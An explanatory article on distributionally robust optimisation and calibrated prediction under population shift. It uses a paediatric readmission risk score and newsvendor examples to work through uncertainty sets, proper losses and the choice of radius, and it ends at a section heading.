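# Distributionally robust optimisation and calibrated prediction for unknown deployment populations

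## Predicting probabilities for a population that has not been sampled

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method of fitting a model when the population it is applied to may differ from the one that supplied the data. It minimises the largest expected loss over a set of populations the model might be applied to, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the available data. The idea comes from operations research. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied the stock decisions of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

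A newsvendor needs only a good order quantity, but a doctor who reads that a child has a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month needs that probability to be accurate for the doctor's own hospital. About 30 in 100 such children there should return, even if the hospital contributed nothing to the data. Minimising a worst-case loss does not obviously produce probabilities with this property.

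### Source, target and a hospital risk score

A predictive model f takes inputs X, such as a patient's age and length of stay, and returns a prediction f(X) of an outcome Y. A loss function puts a number on how far the prediction fell from the outcome; squared error, (f(X) − Y)², is the usual first choice. The expected loss, also called the risk, is the average of that number over an entire population. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain, nobody can compute it, because that would take data on every possible patient. Analysts therefore minimise the average loss over the n training examples they do have,

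(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It rests on the assumption that the model will go to work in the population that produced the examples. The population behind the training data is the source; the one in which people use the model is the target.

Goodman and colleagues built a risk score for children's hospitals from 48,019 stays at a single US hospital. It predicts whether a child will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and consists of three models: one for infants under six months, one for older children with another stay in the previous six months, and one for older children without. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied the score to 835,169 discharges from 47 other hospitals.

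The models ranked children by risk about as well at other hospitals as at the original one. For recently admitted children, the chance that a child who returned had a higher score than a child who did not was 0.73 at the original hospital in 2019, and the median at the other hospitals was also 0.73. But Carroll and colleagues found adequate agreement between predicted and observed risk at only 3 of the 47 hospitals for the recently admitted children, and at 9 for each of the other two models. At one hospital the predictions were too low across the whole range, and at another they were too high, increasingly so for the children at greatest risk. The count is a little harsh, because the criterion was a significance test, which can detect small discrepancies when each hospital has thousands of discharges. Still, a doctor at most of these hospitals could not have relied on the percentages being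 accurate.

### How two populations can differ

Data from the source population support no conclusion about the target population without some assumption about how the two are related. Most of the literature uses a few standard assumptions.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. The hospital where the readmission score was developed sent 21.4% of its patients through intensive care, against 13.4% at the others, and kept more of them for three days or longer. If the hospitals had differed only in their mix of inputs, two children with identical inputs would have had the same chance of readmission at any of them, and a model that had learned those chances correctly would have needed no repair. But Dockès and colleagues point out that an over-constrained model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, may fit well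 in only part of the input space, and covariate shift can move the patients into the part where it fits badly. A score built from four to seven predictors, mostly sorted into coarse categories, could easily have this problem.

Under label shift, the outcome rate changes but the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays fixed. For example, a disease may become rarer while sick people have the same symptoms as before. Bayes' rule then gives an exact correction, which multiplies the odds of each prediction by the target odds of the outcome divided by the source odds. Among the young infants in the readmission data, the outcome rate was 11.1% at the original hospital and 7.6% elsewhere. If label shift explained all of that difference, a predicted risk of 30% should become 22%.

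However, the label-shift correction requires the outcome rate in the target population. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports that the classifier's probabilities were consistently too high or too low where dengue was rarer or more common than in the training data. Given the prevalence in the new population, the correction could fix these errors for many pairs of datasets, but attempts to estimate that prevalence without new diagnoses failed.

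Under subpopulation shift, the target population contains the same groups as the source but in different proportions. In the notation of *Mind the GAP* (2024), the target distribution is Σ β_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution within group g and the weights β_g are unknown at training time. In the readmission data, across all three classes of patient, 15.5% of discharges from the original hospital in 2019 led to a readmission, against 11.2% at the other hospitals. If the original hospital had the other hospitals' mix of classes but kept its own rate within each class, its overall rate would be 13.8%. By this rough estimate, the mix of classes accounts for about two fifths of the gap, and differences within the classes account for the rest.

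That leaves conditional shift, where the probability of the outcome given the inputs changes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example. In the source, 20% of people up to the age of 40 have a disease and 40% of older people do. In the target, the figures are 10% and 50%. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so monitoring only the overall rate would not reveal the change. Yet a model that has learned the source rates is off by ten percentage points for every person in the target.

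Conditional shift often comes from something outside the model's inputs. The readmission score counts only returns to the same hospital, so in a city with a second children's hospital nearby, some children would be readmitted there and not counted, with no change in their recorded inputs. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases, including a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk, possibly because clinics had moved from six-core to twelve-core biopsies and pathologists had changed how they grade tumours. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), missing variables and hidden confounders make conditional shift common in tabular data, such as hospital and bank records. In image recognition, where people everywhere label the same picture the same way, covariate shift is the more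 common problem.

These categories overlap. Label shift generally changes the probability of the outcome given the inputs too, so it is a well-behaved special case of conditional shift. Subpopulation shift amounts to covariate shift if the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, and can produce conditional shift if they do not. Clinical researchers also have their own terms, such as case-mix shift, event-rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*.

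### Calibration, and why users with their own costs need it

A model is calibrated in a population if, for every prediction p that it issues, a fraction p of the cases with that prediction turn out positive. In symbols, E[Y | f(X) = p] = p. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so the same score can be calibrated in one hospital and not in the next, as with the readmission score.

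Good ranking does not make up for poor calibration. Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a heart attack model whose probabilities are all twenty times too low. The model still ranks patients correctly, but a patient whose true risk is 40% is told it is 2% and forgoes a treatment that would have helped.

Calibration matters most when the people who act on a prediction are not the people who trained the model. Suppose a follow-up visit costs one unit and reliably prevents a readmission that would cost ten. The visit is then worth making whenever the risk exceeds 10%. For a hospital where a readmission costs four units, the threshold is 25%. The developers of the score know neither figure, and they need not, provided that the score is calibrated. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, restate the general result: whatever a user's costs, treating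 a calibrated prediction as the true probability and choosing the cheapest action is optimal on average over the population. (Optimal, that is, among rules that use only the prediction. A user who knows more about the patient may do better.)

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, study long sequences of forecasts and prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee for all bounded utility functions at once: nobody who acts on the forecasts as if they were true could have gained, in the long run, by systematically responding to some forecast value with a different action. Miscalibrated forecasts may not harm some users, but there is always a possible user who loses by acting on them.

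Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second forecaster's predictions don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Proper losses and what they measure

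A single score can measure both the honesty and the usefulness of a forecast only if it comes from a proper loss, which is one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Many natural-looking losses are not proper. Suppose an event has a true rate of 0.2 and the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The truthful forecast of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.32, but a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of only 0.2, so a forecaster who minimises absolute error will report a probability of 0.

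Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is proper, and a line of algebra shows why. Let the true rate be q and the prediction p. With probability q the outcome is 1 and the loss is (1 − p)²; otherwise the outcome is 0 and the loss is p². Hence

E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared gap between prediction and truth, and only p = q makes it vanish. The second does not contain p at all. It is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. No forecaster who knows only the rate can do anything about it. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

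The same split holds for every proper loss and for models that issue many different predictions. Let C be the actual outcome rate among the cases that share a given prediction. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write the decomposition as

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[H(C)].

Here H(q) is the generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss that any forecast can achieve when the true rate is q, and d(p, q) is the extra loss from forecasting p instead. For squared error, H(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)². Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, and for this loss H is Shannon's entropy and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term of the sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement, which is low when the predictions separate the cases well.

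Berta and colleagues show that refinement is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, which replaces each predicted value with the one that gives the lowest loss. Both rain forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but the one who always announces 50% has a refinement of 0.25, while the other has a refinement of zero. A third forecaster who announces 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones also has a refinement of zero, but a calibration error of 1/16. Recalibration removes this error by changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%, but it cannot reduce the loss of the forecaster who always announces 50%.

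Studies often report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between a prediction and the actual outcome rate among the cases that share it. Analysts never observe that rate directly, so they usually sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *V-ECE* that this estimate tends to be too high and depends on the number of bins.

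Both terms in the decomposition refer to a single population, and a shift can move them in opposite directions. In the earlier example, a disease affects 20% of the young and 40% of the old in the source. A model that predicts those rates has a calibration error of zero there and a refinement of 0.20, the average of 0.16 and 0.24. In the target, where the rates are 10% and 50%, the calibration error rises to 0.01 and the refinement drops to 0.17. The expected squared error therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.18, even though the predicted probabilities are now wrong for both age groups.

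### The worst-case objective

DRO replaces the single source population with an uncertainty set U, a collection of distributions to which the target might belong. The analyst then solves

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E_Q is the expected value in population Q. One can read it as a game. The analyst picks a model, an opponent picks the population in U where that model does worst, and the analyst chooses with this reply in mind. The set might contain every distribution within some distance of the training data, or every mixture of a few known groups. If it contains only the training distribution, the problem turns back into ERM.

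If the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of V over the set, its expected loss is at most V in every population in the set, including those that nobody has sampled. ERM gives no such guarantee, but this one applies only if the target population is in the set. A larger set is more likely to include the target, but it may also raise V and cannot lower it.

An upper bound on loss does not guarantee calibration, however. By the formula above, a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an expected squared error of (0.5 − q)² + q(1 − q), which equals 0.25 for any outcome rate q. This bound holds in every population, but the model is calibrated only where the outcome rate is exactly one half. Where the rate is 0.1, the model overstates the risk fivefold.

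This can happen because the bound applies to the sum of calibration error and refinement, which cannot exceed V. When a population's outcomes are predictable, refinement is small, so the predicted probabilities can be far off. At an outcome rate of 0.1, for example, refinement is 0.09, so V = 0.25 allows a squared gap of 0.16 between the prediction and the true rate, which is an error of 0.4. Such errors affect users who make decisions with their own costs. Verma and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee carries over to a user's decisions when the user's costs are consistent with the model's training loss, but they caution that it may not for arbitrary costs.

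### An example with a single number

The simplest case to work out by hand is a model with no inputs, which predicts the same probability, p, for everyone. The outcome rate is 0.2 in the training data and could be anywhere from half to double that in deployment, or 0.1 to 0.4. Because the model has no inputs, the mix of inputs cannot change, and label shift and conditional shift are both just a change in the outcome rate.

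Under squared error, ERM predicts the training average, 0.2. If the deployment rate is still 0.2, the model is calibrated and its expected squared error is 0.16. If the rate is 0.1, the expected squared error is (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10. If the rate is 0.4, it is (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28.

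## How the set of possible target populations is built

In the single-number example, the uncertainty set was the interval of outcome rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and this interval determines the DRO prediction. For any prediction p below one half, the expected squared error p² + q(1 − 2p) grows with the outcome rate q, so the worst rate in the set is 0.4. The best prediction against that rate is also 0.4, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for ERM. If the interval had ended at 0.3, DRO would have predicted 0.3 from the same training data.

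When the inputs include age, diagnosis and length of stay, nobody can list all the candidate populations, so the analyst states a rule for membership. The oldest rules use averages. A moment set, such as the one in Scarf's newsvendor problem, contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues explain that later researchers sought alternatives because very different distributions can share a mean and variance. A moment set therefore always includes some that ample data would rule out, and it has no radius for the analyst to reduce. Most newer sets contain every distribution within some radius of the training distribution, and they differ in their measure of distance.

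### Reweighting the training cases

The simplest way to make a new population out of old data is to count some cases more than others. Give case i a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights averaging 1, and the expected loss in the new population is (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ. A divergence ball limits how uneven the weights can be. The user supplies a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and a radius ρ, and the set contains every reweighting with

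(1/n) Σ φ(wᵢ) ≤ ρ.

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses φ(t) = t log t for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for the chi-square divergence. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) multiplies the chi-square divergence by ½, so a chi-square radius of 0.25 in the 2026 paper is equivalent to 0.125 in the 2018 paper.

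For a yes-or-no outcome with a training rate of 0.2, changing the rate to q gives a chi-square divergence of (q − 0.2)²/0.16. A chi-square ball that just reaches 0.4 has a radius of 0.25 and contains every rate from 0 to 0.4. A Kullback–Leibler ball that just reaches 0.4 has a radius of about 0.105 and extends down to about 0.04. If a user had rates from 0.1 to 0.4 in mind, both balls match the intended upper limit but also include rates below 0.1.

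The choice of φ matters most for extreme weights. Duchi and Namkoong use a family of divergences indexed by a power k, where k = 2 is chi-square and k = 1 is Kullback–Leibler. A lower k penalises large weights on a few cases less, so the set is larger at the same radius and gives broader protection, but learning is slower. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their error bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) when k is at least 2, but like n^(−1/3) when k is 1.5. Ignoring that factor, halving the bound takes four times the data in the first case and eight times in the second.

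Reweighting the training cases cannot add new ones. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a Kullback–Leibler ball excludes every population with members at points where the training distribution has none. The same is true of the chi-square ball. If the original hospital never admitted a child with a certain combination of age and diagnosis, no population that includes such a child will be in the set, whatever the radius.

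### Every subpopulation above a given size

Often the user's worry is about a minority hidden in the data, and then a minimum size is easier to state than a divergence. The set behind conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, needs only a share α between 0 and 1. It contains every population Q for which the training population P is a mixture,

P = βQ + (1 − β)R, with β ≥ α,

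where R can be anything. This amounts to saying that no case has a weight above 1/α. With α = 0.1, the set includes the children from any one district, provided that they make up at least a tenth of the data. It also includes any tenth of the cases picked by hand, whether or not they have anything in common.

The worst member of this set is easy to find: sort the losses and average the largest ones, up to a share α of the data. For training a model there is a more convenient form, called the dual, which takes only a few lines to derive. Pick any number η. Since the weights average 1, subtracting η from every loss and adding it back at the end changes nothing:

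(1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) + η.

Cases with losses below η contribute negative terms to the sum, and dropping them can only raise it. Cases above η have weights of at most 1/α. Hence, for every allowed weighting and every η,

(1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ ≤ (1/α) (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − η)₊ + η,

where (·)₊ turns negative numbers into zero. Now let η be the loss at the edge of the worst α share. Give the full weight of 1/α to every case above it, no weight to the cases below it, and whatever weight is left to the cases exactly at η. Neither step then loses anything, and the two sides are equal. The worst-case loss is therefore

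CVaR_α = min over η of { (1/α) (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − η)₊ + η }.

Five children have predicted readmission risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 20%, and only the last two return to hospital. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.64, with an average of 0.228. For α = 0.4, the worst subpopulation consists of the last two children, whose average loss is 0.50. In the dual, the factor (1/α)(1/n) is 0.5, so setting η = 0.2 gives 0.5 × (0.16 + 0.44) + 0.2 = 0.50. Any η from 0.09 to 0.36 gives the same value, while η = 0 gives 0.57 and η = 0.64 gives 0.64, so the minimum is 0.50, which matches the direct calculation. For α = 0.5, the worst subpopulation contains two and a half children, so the third-largest loss, 0.09, counts half, and the direct calculation and the dual both give 0.418.

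The dual replaces a contest between model and population with a single minimisation over the model's parameters and η, and if the loss is convex in the parameters, the whole problem is convex. At the optimum, only cases with losses above η affect the fit. (The chi-square ball leads to a similar formula in which the excess losses enter squared.)

Duchi and Namkoong use this set to show that DRO can serve hidden groups without group labels. In one of their examples, the groups differ only in their mean. If nine tenths of the cases have mean 0 and one tenth have mean 1, ERM under squared error estimates 0.1. As α falls towards zero, the DRO estimate approaches 0.5, halfway between the two means.

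### Reweighting inputs and outcomes together, or inputs only

Both children in the worst 40% returned to hospital, so the actual rate in that subpopulation is 100%, while their average predicted risk was 30%. The reweighting selected cases by their loss, which depends on the outcome, so it also selected them by outcome.

In the disease example from the previous section, the model correctly predicts the source rates of 20% for the younger half and 40% for the older half. An ill younger person has a loss of 0.64, an ill older person 0.36, a healthy older person 0.16 and a healthy younger person 0.04. For α = 0.5, the worst subpopulation contains all the ill people, who make up 30% of the source, and enough healthy older people to bring the total to half. The model's expected loss on this subpopulation is 0.336. All the younger people in it and half the older people are ill, which is a drastic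 conditional shift from the source.

An analyst concerned only with covariate shift would not have asked for protection against such a population. Under covariate shift, this model's predictions stay correct, so no protection is needed. Any divergence ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes also allows conditional shift, because its radius limits only the size of the weights, regardless of whether they depend on the inputs or the outcomes. Duchi and Namkoong state that their sets cover joint shifts and are therefore more conservative than methods built for covariate shift. Whether that is a fault depends on the application. Hospital data do undergo conditional shift, but rarely the kind in which every young patient is ill.

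Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, build the set that covariate shift calls for. It contains every subpopulation of the inputs with a share of at least α, while the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays as it was. The dual has the same form as before, but with the expected loss given the inputs in place of the loss itself:

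min over η of { (1/α) E[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊] + η }.

Chance differences in individual outcomes now average out before the sorting. In the disease example, the expected loss is 0.16 for younger people and 0.24 for older people, so the worst half is the older half, whose disease rate is still 40%.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression line through the origin. In their data, 85% of the cases lie to the right of zero and are noisy, while 15% lie to the left, are noiseless and follow the opposite slope. ERM fits the right side and has an average absolute error of 1 on the left, compared with about 0.8 on the right. The worst 15% of cases by individual loss are mostly noisy points on the right, where the fitted line is already right, whereas the worst 15% by expected loss are the neglected group on the left.

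Nobody observes the expected loss given the inputs. An analyst can ask several people to label the same image, but a patient has only one outcome. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the inputs, so that similar cases can substitute for repeated observations of the same case. The user has to supply a limit on how fast it can change. With d inputs and n data points, the error in their guarantee shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+1)), so with nine inputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. They find that the method works much better in practice than this suggests.

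The user can also restrict the shift to one or two of the inputs, such as geographic location, which makes the set smaller and the estimation easier. The basic version leaves out conditional shift, which Duchi and colleagues think may be too optimistic when something unmeasured affects the outcome, as when predicting reoffending without data on income. They propose an extension that allows for unmeasured causes, with a bound that loosens as the effect of those causes grows.

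### Mixtures of known groups

If the training data carry group labels, such as hospital or class of patient, the user can build the set from the groups. Group DRO uses all mixtures Σ q_g P_g of the group distributions, with weights q_g that are nonnegative and sum to 1. This set is the natural one for subpopulation shift and requires no choice of radius.

The set of possible mixtures is infinite but easy to search. The expected loss in a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that the worst mixture therefore always puts all its weight on a single group. Minimising the worst case over all mixtures thus means minimising the loss of the worst group, and training algorithms do this by shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss.

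The set excludes groups absent from the data and any change within groups. In the readmission data, the three classes of patient would be obvious groups, but most of the gap in readmission rates came from differences within the classes, so a typical target hospital lies outside the set. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each group with a ball of nearby distributions and allows all mixtures of these distributions, which reintroduces a radius for each group.

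### Moving cases at a cost

Konti and colleagues use Wasserstein balls, which can include populations with cases that never occurred in the data. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that members of the first must move to turn it into the second. In symbols, it is the minimum of E‖Z − Z′‖ over all ways of pairing members Z of the first population with members Z′ of the second.

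Suppose there are 100 patients and the distance between two patients is their difference in age. A radius of half a year then includes both the population in which every patient is six months older and the one in which only one patient is older, by 50 years, because the average change in age is half a year in each. It excludes populations in which many patients' ages change by a large amount.

Besides the radius, the user must choose the distance itself. This means deciding how many years of age count as much as one earlier admission, and how far apart to place a child who returned and an otherwise identical child who did not. Some analysts make that second distance infinite, so every case keeps its outcome and the overall outcome rate stays fixed. The probability of the outcome given the inputs can still change. For example, moving ill people from age 39 to age 41 lowers the disease rate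 among the younger and raises it among the older. Duchi and colleagues describe the result as a set of shifts in the inputs, which is true but leaves out this change.

Wasserstein balls are harder to compute with. Duchi and Namkoong note that convenient formulas exist only in restricted settings, such as linear regression with squared loss. For neural networks, Konti and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty per unit of distance, then change each training case in small steps that raise its loss until the penalty outweighs the increase in loss.

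### Adding arbitrary cases

All the sets so far limit how the target resembles the source. A contamination set, which goes back to Peter Huber's work on outliers in the 1960s, limits only how much of it does. The user supplies a fraction ε, and the set contains every population of the form (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is completely arbitrary. The worst R puts all its mass wherever the loss is greatest, so the worst-case loss is

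(1 − ε) × (average loss) + ε × (largest possible loss).

If a new case can combine any of the five children's inputs above with either outcome, the largest possible loss is 0.81, which occurs when a child with a predicted risk of 10% returns. No child in the data had that combination. With ε = 0.1, the worst case is 0.9 × 0.228 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.286.

Squared error on probabilities never exceeds 1, so the worst case here is finite. With log loss, or with an outcome such as a house price, the largest possible loss can be infinite. The worst case is then infinite for every ε above zero, whether the model is good or bad, so the objective cannot be used to choose between models. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, avoid this by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data, which they call the bulk. They use one part of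 the data to set the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the mean, and a separate part to set its size. The size includes an allowance for sampling error, so that with high confidence the region holds at least a share 1 − γ of the source population. With 1,000 cases for the second step and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.043, so the guaranteed share cannot exceed about 96%. The objective becomes (1 − ε) times the average loss in the bulk plus ε times the largest loss in the bulk, which is finite. A separate term bounds the contribution of the tail, but it depends on features of the target that cannot be learned from the training data.

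Chen and colleagues also show how contamination relates to conditional value at risk (CVaR). Contamination adds bad cases to the source, while CVaR at α = 1 − ε deletes good ones. A ball in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, allows both. The worst-case loss over this ball is (1 − ε) times CVaR at α = 1 − ε, plus ε times the largest loss.

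They tested the bulk version on California house prices, training on the eastern half of the state's data and testing on the western fifth. Its mean absolute error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein ball, $127,000 for ERM and $130,000 for conditional value at risk. The improvement may not come entirely from the bulk version, because their method also replaced the raw training data with a smooth fitted distribution.

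A second test, on classifying online comments as toxic or not, is more informative about the set itself. Adding contamination to group DRO raised accuracy in the worst of 16 groups from 45.6% to 51.6%. Group DRO trained on the same filtered data without the contamination term reached only 45.3%, so the term helped, although 51.6% is barely better than random guessing between two classes. ERM had the best overall accuracy, at 89.1%, but only 2.2% in its worst group. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better predicted probabilities.

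### What the radius is for

Anyone who uses a ball must choose its radius, and there are two separate reasons to make it larger than zero. First, the training cases are only a sample from the source, so their distribution will differ slightly from the target's even if the target is identical to the source. Second, the target may actually differ from the source.

Sampling error and differences between populations call for radii of different sizes. Suppose again that the outcome rate is 0.2 in the training data. To cover the usual 95% margin of sampling error, a chi-square ball needs a radius of about 3.84/n. With 1,000 cases, that is 0.0038, and the ball contains rates from about 0.175 to 0.225. With 100,000 cases, it contains rates from about 0.1975 to 0.2025. Covering a hospital whose patients have a rate of 0.4 takes a radius of 0.25 in both cases, because more training data reduce sampling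 error but not the difference between the populations.

Much of the theory of DRO concerns sets that shrink as the sample size n grows. Duchi and Namkoong explicitly distinguish a radius of ρ/n, which gives a confidence bound on the expected loss in the source, from the fixed radius needed to protect against a shift. A guarantee stated for DRO may therefore protect only against overfitting. This is harder to see with Wasserstein balls, because the radius that is sure to cover the source shrinks very slowly when there are many variables. With ten variables it falls like n^(−1/10), so even a large dataset leaves a sizeable ball, which may by chance cover a real shift.

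### A bound on the loss in the target

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, ask what a fixed radius achieves in one particular target. They measure regret, the expected loss in the target minus the lowest loss that any allowed model could reach there. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, and assuming that the data and the loss are bounded and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, they prove that with high probability

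regret ≤ L · D(r) + Λ(r) + (J_S − J_T) + statistical error.

D(r) is the distance from the target to the nearest population in the ball around the source. It falls as r grows and reaches zero once the ball contains the target. Λ(r), the penalty for robustness, is the largest amount by which the expected loss of the source's best model can rise within the ball. It grows with r. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses in the source and the target, and their difference does not depend on the method. The statistical error shrinks like n^(−1/2) and does not depend on r.

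The corresponding bound for ERM includes L times the full distance between source and target, and has no penalty. While the target is still outside the ball, enlarging the ball by one unit reduces the distance term by L and adds at most L to the penalty. The bound improves if the source's best model is less fragile than L implies. Once the ball contains the target, enlarging it further can only make the bound worse.

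These are upper limits on regret, and a method with a smaller upper limit need not have a smaller loss. In an example from Li and colleagues, the analyst picks a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|, where z always equals 1 in the source. ERM gives x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. Moving the radius from 0 to 0.9 shifts weight from one term of the bound to the other but doesn't change the decision, and so doesn't change the loss in any possible target.

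### Simulations with a known distance or a known direction

Li and colleagues then simulate a newsvendor with two products, each with a mean demand of 50, and a limit of 105 units on the total order. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. In the target population, the mean demands are different. They restrict DRO's set of possible target distributions to normal distributions with a shifted mean, because with an unrestricted Wasserstein ball the newsvendor's DRO problem reduces to ERM.

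In the first experiment, the analyst knows how far demand will move but not in which direction, and sets the radius to the true distance, which is the best choice one could hope for. Over 500 random directions, DRO had a lower loss than ERM overall, and its advantage grew with the distance, but ERM did better in some directions. Shortages of the second product are more expensive, so the worst case in the ball has high demand for that product, and the robust order shifts towards it. If demand then rises mainly for the first product, ERM does better. DRO still comes out ahead overall because the shortages it prevents cost more than the ones it causes. This explanation would not apply if the shortage cost were 3 for both products.

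In the second experiment the analyst knows the direction and has to guess the distance. The true distance is 16, and the guesses range from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rises mainly for the second product, DRO improves on ERM even if the guess is much too small. When it rises mainly for the first, DRO stays close to ERM for small guesses, sometimes slightly ahead, and falls further behind as the guess grows. Knowing the direction does not help, because the analyst can use the guess only to set the ball's radius, and the ball extends equally far in every direction, including towards demands that the analyst knows will not occur.

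A larger simulation, in which demand rises at all ten stores, shows another drawback of a large radius. DRO generally had lower total costs than ERM when the guessed shift was smaller than the true one, but it overstocked heavily and did substantially worse than ERM when the guess was too large and stock was cheap. Li and colleagues also test robust satisficing, a rival method that fixes a tolerable loss in the source and limits how fast the loss can grow with distance from the source. It tends to beat DRO when the direction of the shift is known and the guess is far too small, and to do worse than DRO when only the distance is known.

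All of this concerns order quantities, where the problem specifies how much each error costs. A predicted probability has to serve users for whom the same error has different consequences, so it has no equivalent of the expensive second product, which made a lopsided hedge better on average.

### Setting the radius without data from the target

In practice the distance is usually unknown too, so analysts use substitutes. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two, though they call a general theory of the right choice an open question. One is to sort the training cases by outcome into five equal groups, hold back a fifth of each group, and choose the radius and divergence that give the lowest loss on the worst held-back group. The other is to tune on a small dataset from a subpopulation known to be worse than average. In their simulations, both gave good results in the worst subpopulation and moderately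 worse results on average. Chen and colleagues choose ε for house prices by leaving out one geographic block of the training region at a time. All these methods use variation within the source as a proxy for the difference between source and target. That may be reasonable for neighbouring districts, but it can't reveal a change that has no counterpart in the training data, such as a new way of grading tumours.

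Another option is to ask people who know the field. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025), the analyst estimates how much each numerical input is likely to move, and the method turns these estimates into a radius and a set of costs for moving each input. The method kept its performance in tests with imprecise estimates. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead use held-out outcomes to find where a forecast puts too much or too little probability, and reshape the ball accordingly. They point out that a badly shaped ball needs a larger radius to include the true population, and so also includes many implausible ones. But their guarantee needs outcomes from the population in which the forecast will be used, so it does not apply when that population is unsampled.

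Sometimes no radius helps. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) describes a portfolio problem in which the robust solution does worse out of sample than the ordinary one at every level of robustness above zero. Careful tuning here would set the radius to zero, which is ERM.

The training data alone cannot determine the radius. The original hospital's records are the same whether the score is next used at a hospital where its predictions are nearly right or at one where they are far too low, so a rule that uses only those records must give the same radius for both. Chen and colleagues likewise say that the training data do not identify ε. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general.

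An analyst often has partial knowledge of the target population. For example, they may have no patients from it but know from public statistics that the mean age is between 40 and 45. Sutter and colleagues find the population closest to the training data in Kullback–Leibler divergence that satisfies this condition, then put a small ball around it to allow for sampling error. If the training patients are 50 on average, the method gives more weight to the younger ones until the mean is 45. The weights depend on age alone, so the procedure assumes that the probability of disease at a given age is the same in both populations. If that is wrong, the ball is centred on the wrong population, and its small radius offers little protection.

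Still, the mean age is more informative than a radius because it gives the direction of the shift. So does the outcome rate, which under label shift also allows an exact correction, so no worst case is needed. A radius makes most sense when an analyst has seen several earlier targets, knows roughly how far they lay from the source, and found no pattern in their direction. The 47 hospitals in the readmission study could provide such a record. A radius large enough to cover most of them would be reasonable for a forty-eighth hospital, assuming it is no more unusual than the others.

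## Why the worst-case objective penalises squared error

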